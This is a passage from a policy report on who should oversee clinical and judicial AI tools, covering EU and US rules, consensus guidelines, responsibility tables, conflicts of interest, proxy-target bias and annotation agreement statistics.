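A developer that lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly. A private hospital could therefore buy a sepsis alert in 2029 and have no high-risk duties under the Act, if the same model was on the market before August 2028. The exemption ends for systems intended for public authorities, whose developers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. That deadline will apply to court tools and probably to some tools in public hospitals.

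Medical devices may also face lighter requirements. By 2 August 2027 the European Commission must specify where existing product law gives equivalent protection, and it can then limit some of the Act's requirements for those products. It can limit Article 14 but not Article 26, so a device maker might be excused from part of the design duty, but the hospital would still have to find a competent person to oversee the device.

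Two smaller changes affect monitoring. The Commission will publish guidance and a voluntary template for developers' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, instead of the compulsory template it had been due to issue. Deployers may also now process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. A hospital could use such data to check whether its sepsis alert misses more cases in one ethnic group than in another. The new article explicitly does not oblige deployers to look for bias.

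### The weaker duty to train staff

Article 4 already applies and covers all AI systems, including scribes and chatbots that aren't high-risk. Its original text required developers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy.

The European Union replaced this in July 2026. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account what their staff already know, where they will use the tool and on whom. They do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy. The regulation's preamble cites the burden on smaller businesses as the reason for the change, and makes the Commission and member states responsible for helping with training and examples.

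Under the old wording, an inspector could have asked a hospital with a new AI scribe whether its doctors knew enough to spot an invented symptom in a draft note. Now the hospital could probably satisfy the article by offering a course, even if some of the doctors learned very little from it.

Article 26 is stricter, because people who oversee high-risk tools must actually have the necessary competence and training. Until it takes effect, only the weaker duty applies. A hospital that wants to know whether its training works will have to test its staff voluntarily.

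### FUTURE-AI and how its experts agreed

*FUTURE-AI* covers more of a tool's life than the other medical guidelines. Its consortium has 117 members from 50 countries, including computer scientists, clinicians, ethicists and social scientists. They developed the guideline over two years using a modified Delphi method, in which experts rate proposals, see the results and comments, and then rate revised versions.

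Six groups of three experts, all from European projects on medical imaging, first drew up 55 recommendations. The consortium then grew to 72 members and surveyed them. It kept proposals with more than 90% agreement for discussion, merged others and dropped those that prescribed a particular method. This left 22 recommendations and 16 points of dispute. Later rounds widened the scope from imaging to all of healthcare and brought the total to 30 recommendations.

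Then 44 experts who hadn't taken part in the early rounds commented on the draft. They came from a wider range of countries and included patient advocates and regulatory specialists. Four online meetings in June 2023 dealt with the remaining disputes, and in the final vote no more than 5% of voters disagreed with any recommendation.

The experts reached agreement partly by dropping proposals that divided them. One would have had third parties carry out clinical evaluations, but members thought this impractical on a large scale, especially where resources are limited. Dropping it makes the guideline easier to follow, but leaves more of the testing to people with an interest in the tool's success. The vote is also not evidence that hospitals following the guideline make fewer mistakes, because the consortium surveyed opinions and did not measure outcomes.

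*FUTURE-AI* recommends that developers build interfaces that let users verify a tool's inputs and results. It also recommends that the people overseeing the tool carry out specific quality checks, such as flagging biases, errors or implausible explanations, and overrule it when necessary. Nicholson Price also wants reviewers to have defined tasks like these.

The guideline also goes well beyond output review:

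- Before relying on a tool, a hospital needs evidence that it works on local patients and fits local routines. If it performs worse there, someone should recalibrate it and test it again.
- The tool should come with a system for periodic audits, for example every year, to find drift, new biases and changes in how its users make decisions.
- A log should record the tool's predictions alongside the clinicians' decisions. With outcomes added, a hospital could find out whether its doctors' overrides were right.
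- Developers should provide the training.

The experts rated each of these "recommended" for a research prototype and "highly recommended" for a tool meant for patients. They were less definite about who should do the work. The recommendation on local testing does not specify who should carry it out. The one on governance is that hospitals should assign auditing, maintenance and supervision, for example to IT teams and healthcare administrators. The recommendations mention clinicians mostly as people developers should consult.

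### American and international guidance for medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let health professionals review the basis of each recommendation for themselves, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on this exemption to be more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation when only one option makes clinical sense.

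A tool that suggests drugs and shows the guideline behind each suggestion could qualify. An urgent sepsis alarm is unlikely to qualify, because staff have little time to examine how the software reached its score. The exemption depends on a doctor's ability to check the output, and the experiments on automation bias give some reason to doubt that ability. The FDA also does not check an exempt tool's design or later performance, so a hospital that buys one has more reason to do its own testing.

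For software that still counts as a device, the FDA, Health Canada and the British medicines regulator published ten principles of good machine-learning practice in 2021. Under these principles, developers should draw on clinical expertise throughout a product's life, test how the human and the AI perform together, and monitor models after release. The principles are not binding. They are written for developers and contain little guidance for hospitals on how to test a tool on their own wards.

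The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, fill part of that gap. In September 2025 they jointly advised healthcare organisations to set up governance for AI, assess risk and bias, monitor quality, report safety events and train staff. *From Human Oversight to Human-in-the-Loop* notes that guidance of this kind turns broad principles into structures such as oversight committees and channels for reporting AI incidents. The joint guidance is voluntary, so a hospital doesn't lose its accreditation by ignoring it. It covers the use of AI tools in much more detail than their creation.

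In 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) published general guidance on AI for health. It called for patients and clinicians to help evaluate tools during development and use, and for regulators to establish points of human supervision at both stages. According to *From Human Oversight to Human-in-the-Loop*, the WHO also warns that adding AI to overburdened clinics without changing workloads will not produce meaningful oversight. In 2024, the WHO published guidance on large models that handle text, images and other data. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, the WHO makes more than forty recommendations in this guidance and warns that such models can encourage automation bias among health professionals.

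*From Human Oversight to Human-in-the-Loop* finds that the guidelines all say little about mental workload and alert fatigue, and that measures of whether oversight works are still immature. A hospital can follow several guidelines closely without knowing how many sepsis alarms a nurse can assess properly in one shift.

### Guidance for judges

Guidance for individual judges mostly covers what they type into AI tools and how they use the output. The October 2025 guidance for judges in England and Wales says they are personally responsible for anything produced in their name. It also says they should understand the basic limits of AI, check its output, and keep private information out of public chatbots. This is sound advice for judges using chatbots, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the courts service should buy a particular transcription tool.

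American federal courts have had interim guidance on AI since July 2025. Robert Conrad, who directs the courts' administrative office, described it to Senator Grassley that October, after the two withdrawn rulings. The guidance cautions judges against delegating core functions such as deciding cases, calls for users to verify AI output, and encourages courts to write local policies. In December 2025, some judges in the Northwestern University survey still had no AI policy in their chambers.

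California's Rule 10.430, which is binding, required any state court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy on its use by December 2025. The policy must keep confidential information out of public systems, prohibit unlawful discrimination and require users to take reasonable steps to correct false or biased output. It must cover court staff, and also judges when they do work other than deciding cases. A separate, nonbinding standard describes what judges "should" do when deciding cases. This division protects judicial independence, but it means that the stricter rules apply to the less consequential work.

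Generative AI prompted these documents, and they offer little guidance on pretrial risk scores. California covers those scores in a separate law, passed in 2019, which requires pretrial agencies to validate their tools at least once every three years and publish information about how the tools work. A judge who read only California's AI rule would miss the state's clearest monitoring duty, which falls on the agency rather than the judge.

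### Guidance for court systems

Documents addressed to whole court systems cover more of a tool's life. The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) adopted a non-binding ethical charter on judicial AI in 2018. Under the charter, designers should draw widely on the expertise of judges, prosecutors and lawyers, which gives judges a part in creation. The charter also suggests that independent experts could audit the tools and that courts should train users.

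UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, published non-binding guidelines for courts and tribunals in December 2025. Their fifteen principles include human oversight, auditability and participatory design, in which future users help shape a tool. The guidelines give separate advice to judicial organisations and to individual judges, which is useful because a judge can check a quotation but usually can't audit a supplier.

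In March 2025, Brazil's National Council of Justice adopted Resolution 615, which binds nearly all of the country's courts. It sorts judicial AI by risk and requires courts to assess the impact of high-risk tools, audit them regularly and monitor them continuously. Courts must also train the people who use AI. The resolution goes further than the EU on some predictions by barring tools that assess people's traits or behaviour to forecast crime or reoffending as grounds for a judicial decision. This would probably rule out tools like the Public Safety Assessment.

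The resolution is much less strict about disclosure. A judge who has used generative AI to help write a decision may mention it but doesn't have to. This may help explain why so few Brazilian judges systematically disclose their use of AI.

### Who receives each duty

The table shows who has a task at each stage under eight of these instruments. "Nobody" means that the instrument assigns no specific task at that stage, though another law may.

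| Instrument | Binding? | Creation | Implementation | Monitoring | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk tools | Yes, mostly from 2027 or 2028 | Developer | Hospital or court | Developer, and hospital or court | Hospital or court |
| *FUTURE-AI* | No | Developer, consulting clinicians | Nobody named | Hospital, for example its IT team | Developer |
| FDA machine-learning principles | No | Developer, with clinical experts | Nobody | Developer | Developer, through information for users |
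| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | No | Nobody | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital |
| Judges' guidance, England and Wales | No | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Judge |
| California Rule 10.430 | Yes | Nobody | Court, by adopting a policy | Nobody | Nobody |
| Brazil's Resolution 615 | Yes | Court | Court | Court | Court |
| UNESCO guidelines | No | Court system | Court system | Court system | Court system and judge |

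Guidance for individual judges covers creation and monitoring in less depth than medical guidance does, but the rules for courts are not always less demanding. Brazil requires its courts to audit high-risk tools, whereas an American hospital can decline to follow the Joint Commission's advice on monitoring. The difference in coverage has more to do with each document's audience. Medical guidance is usually written for developers and hospitals, which can test a tool on thousands of cases, while much of the court guidance is written for a judge using a chatbot alone, who can't test it at that scale. Medical guidance is also more detailed about how to monitor, perhaps because hospitals can check more of their tools' outputs against later outcomes.

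Doctors and judges receive very few of these duties. In the table, only judges have a task of their own, which is to understand the tools they use. Doctors share their expertise with developers, but none of the four instruments that cover medicine makes a doctor responsible for testing a tool locally or monitoring its performance. A hospital could satisfy Article 26 by choosing a doctor, a nurse or a data analyst to oversee the tool, as long as that person has the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

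## Assigning duties to named professionals

Most rules let a hospital or court choose who oversees its AI tools, so someone there has to assign the duties. It helps to define each duty first, then check that the person being considered can do it, and only then name them. A hospital that starts with names can easily end up with a doctor who is "responsible for AI" but doesn't know what that involves.

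### What the person is there to do

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person in the loop might play. They had in mind people involved in a single decision, but the list can also help in choosing someone to configure or monitor a tool. Below are examples of the roles, and people suited to them, for the sepsis alert, the pretrial score and breast screening.

| Role | Purpose | Example | Suitable person |
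|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Fix errors, allow for unusual circumstances or counter bias | A patient's heart rate is high because she has just climbed the stairs | A nurse for one patient, an analyst for patterns |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the tool when it fails | The sepsis alert breaks down overnight | The senior nurse on shift |
| Justification | Give reasons for a decision | A defendant asks why he can't go home | The judge |
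| Dignity | Treat the people affected as people | A defendant explains that he cares for his mother | The judge |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | A family asks why nobody treated their father's sepsis | Someone who could have prevented the harm |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something | A hospital appoints an "AI lead" just before an inspection | Anyone |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A court requires a second signature before detention | Someone who is in no hurry |
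| Warm body | Protect a job | A professional body wants a radiologist on every scan | A member of that profession |
| Interface | Pass information between the tool and people | A clerk enters the nine facts and explains the scores | A trained clerk |

Most people probably expect a human in the loop to correct errors, and this can make a large difference. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect benefit fraud. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check, and if nobody replied, it began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues cite an audit that found 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed them. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, and a 44% error rate is still very high.

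Correcting one case and correcting bias are different jobs. A nurse can see that a patient is out of breath from climbing the stairs, but finding a bias takes an analyst with thousands of records, who would be little help in assessing that patient.

The roles also need different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who justifies a decision needs to understand how the tool reached its score but not to change it. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people considered legal decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved, but they cared far more about whether the data had been gathered for that decision or compiled by a third party. A court that hopes a judge's involvement will make a risk score more acceptable should therefore also look at where the score's data comes from.

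Crootof and colleagues think it may be legitimate to hold a person responsible if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Someone without these may be a "liability sponge", who absorbs the blame for harm they couldn't have prevented. Similarly, Toro-Tobon argues that the phrase "clinician in the loop" is moving responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

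People sometimes present a warm body role, which protects human jobs, as a way to correct errors. Radiologists who insist on reading every scan may be worried about errors, their jobs or both. If the concern is errors, better software might be a cheaper remedy, so Crootof and colleagues want people to say openly when they are also trying to protect jobs.

### Whether the person can do it

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets four conditions for an effective overseer. The person needs causal power, which is the ability to change what the system does or the effects of what it does. They need epistemic access, or enough knowledge to tell when and how to act. They need self-control, which exhaustion or a very dull job can take away. They also need fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk.

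The first three conditions come from philosophical accounts of moral responsibility. On this view, an overseer is effective if they are morally responsible for reducing the risk and want to reduce it. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much is enough. They don't count monitoring a system's performance as oversight, but they think the conditions fit many other roles in the life of an AI system. Their paper is conceptual, and they did not test whether people who meet the conditions prevent more harm.

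Suppose a hospital wants an intensive care doctor to monitor its sepsis alert. She knows a great deal about sepsis but may not know that the laboratory changed a test last month. She lacks causal power if only the developer can change the alert's threshold and it ignores her requests. Sterz and colleagues call choices that make no real difference, such as sending those requests, "pseudo-options". She may also lack self-control if she reads the monthly figures after a night shift.

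Holding the lead accountable could make her more careful, but Sterz and colleagues point out that it can also backfire. If people have to file a report every time they override a system, they may stop overriding it when they can't easily explain their reasons. A hospital that wants its lead to suspend a doubtful alert shouldn't require much more paperwork for suspending it than for leaving it on.

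Time and access to data need separate checks. Sterz and colleagues discuss time mainly as having enough seconds to react to a warning, but a professional lead is more likely to run short of hours in the week. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, doctors described growing expectations that they would supervise AI systems and help evaluate and develop them, on top of their clinical work. Reading 40 charts a month at ten minutes each would take the sepsis lead nearly seven hours. Unless the hospital gives her those hours, she will probably rush the work or do it at home.

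Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that used AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. It lists four components of effective oversight: knowledge of the system, observation of what it does, control over it and timely intervention. A sepsis alert is much simpler than an AI agent, but its lead can't observe it properly if the developer keeps the alert log to itself or nobody links the alerts to patients' final diagnoses. A judge who monitors a risk score likewise needs records of arrests and missed hearings, which may belong to other agencies.

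### Looking for a ready-made scheme

Our search found no published scheme that gives both doctors and judges duties in creation, implementation, monitoring and education, although one may exist. The four stages are therefore just a convenient way to order the work.

The closest match, a diagram by the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), covers only medicine and has three loops. In the design loop, people evaluate and address users' needs. In the clinical loop, clinicians judge whether, when and how an output should inform care. The governance loop covers suitable uses, accountability, monitoring and performance standards. These loops correspond roughly to creation, output review, and a mixture of implementation and monitoring. Education has no separate loop.

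Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, looked for practical aids to governing AI, such as questionnaires, code and detailed guides. They started with 1,313 papers and ended with 226 aids, which they sorted by who each was for and which of nine stages it addressed. The stages run from deciding whether an AI system is worthwhile to monitoring it in use, and do not include education.

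Most of the aids were for designers and developers handling data or building and testing models. Far fewer were for leaders, deployers and users, so a hospital manager or judge has less to choose from than a software engineer. Only 36.3% came with any evidence that their creators had checked whether the aids were usable or effective. This is a generous count, because Kuehnert and colleagues accepted hypothetical case studies as evidence.

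Suksakul and colleagues note that the general risk management framework from NIST, the American standards agency, describes what an organisation should achieve but gives no concrete way to assign roles. A hospital or court therefore has to work out most of the division of duties itself.

### A responsibility table for each tool

The tables below are suggestions, and they assume that the hospital and the court adopt a tool that someone else developed. "Does" means that the professional carries out the work, "decides" means that they have the final say on a question, and "can suspend" means that they can stop the tool for everyone.

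For the sepsis alert, the hospital's medical director makes its decisions and its data team does most of its work:

| Stage | Developer | Deployer (hospital) | Professional lead (intensive care doctor) | Users (nurses and ward doctors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | Does: builds the alert and documents its limits | Does: supplies past records if needed | Decides: which definition of sepsis and how much warning to accept | Do: describe the warnings they could act on |
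| Implementation | Does: provides documents and access for testing | Does: tests the alert on local patients. Decides: whether to launch it | Decides: the threshold and the response to an alert. Can suspend: the launch | Do: try out the alert and report problems |
| Monitoring | Does: reports faults and software changes. Can suspend: a faulty version | Does: compares alerts with diagnoses. Can suspend: the alert | Decides: whether it still works well enough. Can suspend: the alert | Do: report missed cases. Decide: whether to override an alert for their own patient |
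| Education | Does: provides training materials | Does: gives staff time to train | Decides: what users must know. Can suspend: use on wards with untrained staff | Do: complete the training and say what is unclear |

For the pretrial score, a small panel of judges with a named chair serves as professional lead. The court's administrators and analysts work for the deployer:

| Stage | Developer | Deployer (court) | Professional lead (panel of judges) | Users (judges at first hearings) |
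|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | Does: chooses and weights the facts, and publishes both | Does: supplies past records if needed | Decides: whether bail law lets judges consider the outcomes it predicts | Do: explain what they need to know at a hearing |
| Implementation | Does: explains how to calculate the scores | Does: tests the scores on local defendants | Decides: the table of recommendations and whether to launch. Can suspend: the launch | Do: try the printout on old cases |
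| Monitoring | Does: reports problems that other courts have found | Does: compares scores with outcomes for released defendants. Can suspend: printouts that contain calculation errors | Decides: whether the score is still good enough. Can suspend: the score | Do: record why they depart from it. Decide: each case |
| Education | Does: provides a manual | Does: arranges sessions for new judges and clerks | Decides: what users need to know. Can suspend: use until new judges have had a session | Do: attend and ask questions |

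The main difference is that a medical director can launch the sepsis alert, but only judges can launch the risk score. If the law gives someone else control of bail recommendations, the court's table has to change.

In both tables, users check individual outputs and analysts monitor the tool's overall performance. *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (2025) describes a similar division in policing, where investigators should assess each result and data scientists should regularly monitor the system. Users also have to report what they see. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* argues that clinicians shouldn't be "mere recipients at a one-way conveyor belt" and that, with institutional support, their judgements can help improve the tool. It also argues that patients should help interpret the tool's outputs, and a hospital that agrees could add a column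 for patients to its table.

Several people can suspend the alert because waiting for one absent doctor could be dangerous. Restarting it should be harder, and probably needs the agreement of both the lead and the medical director. Suspension is also risky because nurses who rely on the alert may miss cases without it. The hospital therefore needs a fallback, such as more frequent checks of temperature and blood pressure.

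Each table also needs real names, deputies and phone numbers, and these need to appear outside the policy document so that a nurse who sees the alert misfire at night can reach someone. In *It's still 100% on me* (2026), doctors who considered an AI tool for recommending drugs wanted its outputs to come with contact details for people who could independently check those outputs. They also wanted to know how to give feedback and get help with the tool's performance.

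In practice, people may still divide duties differently from what is written. Suksakul and colleagues studied a software company's customer-support chatbot and interviewed eight AI experts. They found that people often negotiated authority according to expertise and context rather than formal roles. This flexibility can be useful. The chatbot's first version relied on manuals and often gave answers that didn't match how support staff solved problems, so the company redesigned it and let those staff update its topics. But a hospital should know if a junior analyst has actually been choosing the threshold, because somebody may need to check that work.

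Departments may also disagree. The American Medical Association's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* is meant to help clinicians, IT, operations and procurement teams reach consensus on a tool's performance, risks and requirements. Someone needs the final say if they can't agree, for example when procurement wants a cheaper alert that the doctors don't trust.

### A judge who configures a tool for her own cases

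Sterz and colleagues warn of a role conflict when the person overseeing a system also uses it to make decisions. In their example, a manager has to invite only the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. The manager may not want to correct it if that means inviting people who seem less suitable.

A judge who writes the pretrial score's table of recommendations and then hears bail cases is in a similar position. Each recommendation partly repeats her own earlier opinion, even though it may look like a second opinion. She may also be reluctant to admit that the table works badly. If she changes the table while a defendant is waiting for a hearing, he could reasonably suspect that she had his case in mind.

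Excluding every judge who hears bail cases would waste the expertise of the people who know the hearings best. A panel is a reasonable compromise, especially if it publishes each version of the table, changes it only on fixed dates, and applies the changes only to future cases. An analyst who has no part in the decisions can then compare the recommendations with what happened.

The conflict is milder when a judge writes instructions for a chatbot that produces timelines, because she can check a timeline against the filings. Instructions for drafting rulings are riskier because they could favour one side in a whole class of cases. Keeping a copy of the instructions would at least let somebody examine them later.

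### A government agency that supplies the tool

An agency with money and technical staff may be the only body that can build or maintain a risk score. Its influence over bail hearings is a concern because its aims, even if proper, may differ from the court's. For example, an agency under pressure to reduce jail costs may prefer a table that recommends more releases, while an agency that fears bad publicity may prefer one that recommends fewer releases.

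A court can deal with much of this by having the agency maintain the software and calculate the scores, while judges approve the table and keep the power to suspend it. The agency should also tell the judges before it changes anything. A judge who can only reject scores in individual cases doesn't have enough causal power to oversee the tool, because other judges still receive its recommendations.

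Judges also need data that the pretrial agency hasn't selected for them. Under California's law on pretrial scores, these agencies validate their own tools, so a cautious court might ask a university to repeat the analysis. Repeating it costs money, and the agency may control the court's budget. Independent testing is less necessary for transcription software, because its output is easier to check.

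### A doctor with a stake in the product

Suppose the doctor who invented a hospital's sepsis alert receives a share of the sales. She probably understands it better than anyone else at the hospital, and she can meet the conditions for knowledge, power and self-control. But Sterz and colleagues say that someone with conflicting interests may still be ineffective, because that person may not want to make the effort to reduce a risk. They find little direct equivalent of this condition, which they call fitting intentions, in the EU AI Act, which focuses on actions rather than motives. The Act's requirements for competence, training, authority and support therefore wouldn't obviously stop the hospital from appointing her as lead.

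She needs to disclose her interest, but disclosure alone leaves her in charge of the decision. The hospital can still use her knowledge by letting her advise on the alert's threshold and help train staff. Somebody else should decide whether to buy the alert, judge whether it works and have the power to suspend it. She should be free to report a fault, but the hospital shouldn't rely on her to report it first.

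Interests other than money also matter. A researcher may want a tool to succeed because her reputation depends on it, and a radiologist may want one to fail because it threatens his job. The data team may judge a tool it built too leniently. A hospital can't exclude everyone who has an opinion, so it makes more sense to keep people with a large personal stake out of the final decision but let them argue their case.

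### A hospital or court with nobody to appoint

Some institutions have no suitable lead. Nicholson Price gives the example of a clinic in a town without an ophthalmologist. Such a clinic can't have an ophthalmologist check every eye scan, but one elsewhere might be able to oversee the tool by checking a sample. If ten clinics each take 200 eye scans a month, checking all 2,000 at three minutes each takes 100 hours. Checking 20 from each clinic takes ten hours, which one ophthalmologist could fit into a month. The sample may reveal that the tool does badly at a particular clinic, though it won't protect every patient whose scan the tool misreads.

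Small hospitals could share a sepsis lead in the same way. Pooling their records would help, because a hospital with four sepsis cases a month would take a long time to notice that its alert had got worse. The shared lead should still check each hospital's results separately, since the pooled results can look good even when the alert is doing badly at a small site. Someone at each hospital also needs the power to turn the alert off.

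The developer may offer to do the monitoring itself. This is better than no monitoring, but the developer has an interest in finding that the product works. Cohen and colleagues propose review only on appeal, but a small hospital wouldn't learn from that whether its threshold was right, so it would still need a lead.

For a small court, the best shared lead is probably a judge or panel appointed by the wider court system, because a lead from a ministry would again raise the problem of independence. If no such lead is available, the court can limit itself to tools whose output its own staff can check, such as transcripts and legal quotations. It should not use a risk score that nobody can test or suspend.

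## Creation: what clinicians and judges decide before a tool is built

A hospital that buys a sepsis alert can usually adjust the threshold that triggers it, but can't change what the developer trained the software to predict. That choice, like many others, comes before there is any output to review, so doctors and judges who want to influence it have to get involved while the tool is still a proposal.

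### Whether anyone needs the tool

Suppose patients with sepsis do badly at a hospital because antibiotics take two hours to arrive from the pharmacy. An alert would warn doctors earlier, but delivery would still be slow. A ward doctor would probably know about the delay, while a software company might not.

*Important Ethical, Technical, and Epidemiological Considerations in an AI Tool Production (ETEPAI)* (Chew and Ngiam, 2026) reviews 30 guidelines, checklists and similar frameworks and draws up questions to ask before building a medical tool. The questions include whether the tool is necessary, where people should not use it, and what benefit is realistic given the cost and how much work staff can take on. Good reasons to abandon a project include a better alternative, users who won't accept the tool, and a hospital that can't afford to keep it running. The paper combines existing advice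 and does not test whether teams that follow it build better tools.

Courts can ask the same questions. A court worried about missed hearings could try text-message reminders before it commissions a risk score. In Dane County, where bail decisions seem not to have affected how most defendants behaved, even a much better score could have improved outcomes only a little.

### Why the choice of target matters most

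A prediction tool's target is the outcome it learns to predict from past records. Developers need an outcome recorded for thousands of people, but the records often lack the one that doctors or judges care about, so developers have to choose a stand-in.

The best-known example is an American algorithm that used the cost of care as a stand-in for need. Hospitals used its scores to pick patients for a programme that offered extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined it at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

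At the automatic cut-off, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. The algorithm didn't use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including poor access to transport, the demands of work and childcare, and mistrust of the health system. Patients who don't get care cost little, so the algorithm gave them low scores no matter how ill they were.

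An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem because it would have compared predicted costs with actual costs. Changing the cut-off would not have fixed it either, since the patients were ranked in the wrong order. The choice of target matters more than the other decisions because a mistake in it affects the training, the testing and every later setting.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new versions of the algorithm that differed only in their targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring 3% of patients when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions version was worse at finding expensive patients, as its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost version. That weakness matters much less if the programme exists to help the sickest patients than if it exists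 to save money.

The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect target too, because people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. In a separate simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

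Doctors reviewing the scores corrected very little of this. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions 29.2%. A doctor on the design team could have done more good by asking why the tool predicted spending than all the doctors who reviewed its output.

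### Rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending

Courts have a similar problem because nobody has a full record of who commits crimes. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) argues that judges and parole boards want to know whether someone will commit a violent crime, but COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, estimates the chance of rearrest. An arrest depends on what the police do as well as on what the suspect did. The article cites survey data in which Black people made up 29% of drug arrests but only an estimated 12.5% of users of illegal drugs.

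Cofone and Khern-am-nuai conclude that COMPAS can be made fairer without becoming less accurate in the sense that matters. Other researchers, including Sam Corbett-Davies, have argued that common fairness rules sacrifice some public safety. Part of the disagreement is about what accuracy means. A fairer score may be worse at predicting rearrest but as good or better at predicting violent crime, though nobody can check this directly without a record of the crimes actually committed.

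Restricting the target to violent crime helps only partly. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) points out that arrests for rape are rare, so a tool trained on rearrest may underestimate the risk that a sex offender will reoffend. The same bias affects criminal histories, which these tools use as inputs. The paper recommends allowing for the bias or predicting only the type of crime that matters.

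A narrower target also leaves fewer examples to learn from. Suppose a court has records of 10,000 released defendants, of whom 1,500 were arrested again, 200 of them for violence. A tool that uses nine facts about each defendant would have about 167 rearrests per fact, but only about 22 for violence. According to guidance cited by Chew and Ngiam, a tool needs at least 20 examples per fact, and AI models often need more than 200. The court would have just enough examples to build a simple score for violence, but probably not a complicated model.

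Researchers can at least find out how much the stand-in might matter. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) represents the amount of bias in the recorded outcome as a number, which analysts can vary to see whether a tool still looks fair. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) combines real rearrests with simulated reoffending and finds that assumptions about how the two are related affect which facts a tool should use. For example, a defendant's address may predict rearrest because the police patrol that area heavily. Adding the address could make the tool better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crimes.

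Judges don't need to do this analysis, but they can say which outcome the law allows them to consider and ask how the stand-in differs from it. The same exercise is useful for other tools:

| What people want to know | Possible stand-in | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs more care? | Next year's medical costs | People who get too little care seem healthy |
| Who will commit another crime? | Rearrest | Heavier policing looks like higher risk |
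| Who will flee before trial? | A missed hearing | The defendant may have missed the bus |
| Who is developing sepsis? | A sepsis code on the hospital bill | Cases that doctors missed count as healthy |
| Is this discharge summary good? | The doctor signed it without changes | The doctor may have been in a hurry |

### Which data the tool may use

Once the team has a target, it chooses the inputs, and doctors can spot those that give away the answer. Suppose a developer building a sepsis alert counts a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered certain antibiotics, and also uses antibiotic orders as an input. The alert will look very accurate in testing, but it will mostly detect patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis. Chew and Ngiam call this incorporation bias.

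Judges know about other limits. A database may contain sealed juvenile records or dropped charges, which the law may not let a judge consider at a bail hearing. If the score includes them, they can influence the hearing anyway.

Leaving race or another sensitive fact out of a tool doesn't guarantee fairness, as the health-cost algorithm showed. Obermeyer and colleagues could measure the bias only because they had separate records of patients' race. A team may therefore want to keep such facts for testing, where the law allows it, but bar the tool from using them.

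### Which answers count as correct

Sometimes the records contain no usable outcome and experts have to supply one. For a sepsis alert, they might read old patient records and label each one "sepsis" or "not sepsis". A reasonable procedure is:

1. Write instructions with examples, including borderline ones.
2. Have two experts label the same records independently, without seeing each other's labels or any output from the tool.
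3. Measure how often they agree, and find out why they disagree.
4. Clarify the instructions if they caused the problem, then label a new batch.
5. Let the two experts discuss the remaining disputes, with a third deciding if necessary, and keep the original labels.

Independence matters because people who see an answer tend to move towards it, as the mock criminal cases in Spain showed. Hiding later events also helps when they aren't part of the definition, because a doctor who knows that a patient died may be more inclined to find sepsis in the record.

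The percentage of agreement can be misleading because two people will agree on some cases by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could have been. Suppose two doctors each label about 28% of 100 records as sepsis. Labelling at random in those proportions, they would agree on about 60%. If they actually agree on 85 records:

kappa = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

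The doctors therefore achieved 62.5% of the possible agreement beyond chance. This counts as "substantial" on a widely used scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch, but the scale's cut-offs are arbitrary. The agreement may be good enough for the hospital if the 15 disputed records are all mild cases that would get the same treatment anyway. If they include patients who needed intensive care, the definition needs more work.

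The correction makes a bigger difference for rare conditions. Suppose each doctor finds five cases of sepsis in 100 records, but only one record is on both lists. They agree on 92 records, which sounds better than 85. But chance agreement is now 90.5%, so kappa is only about 0.16.

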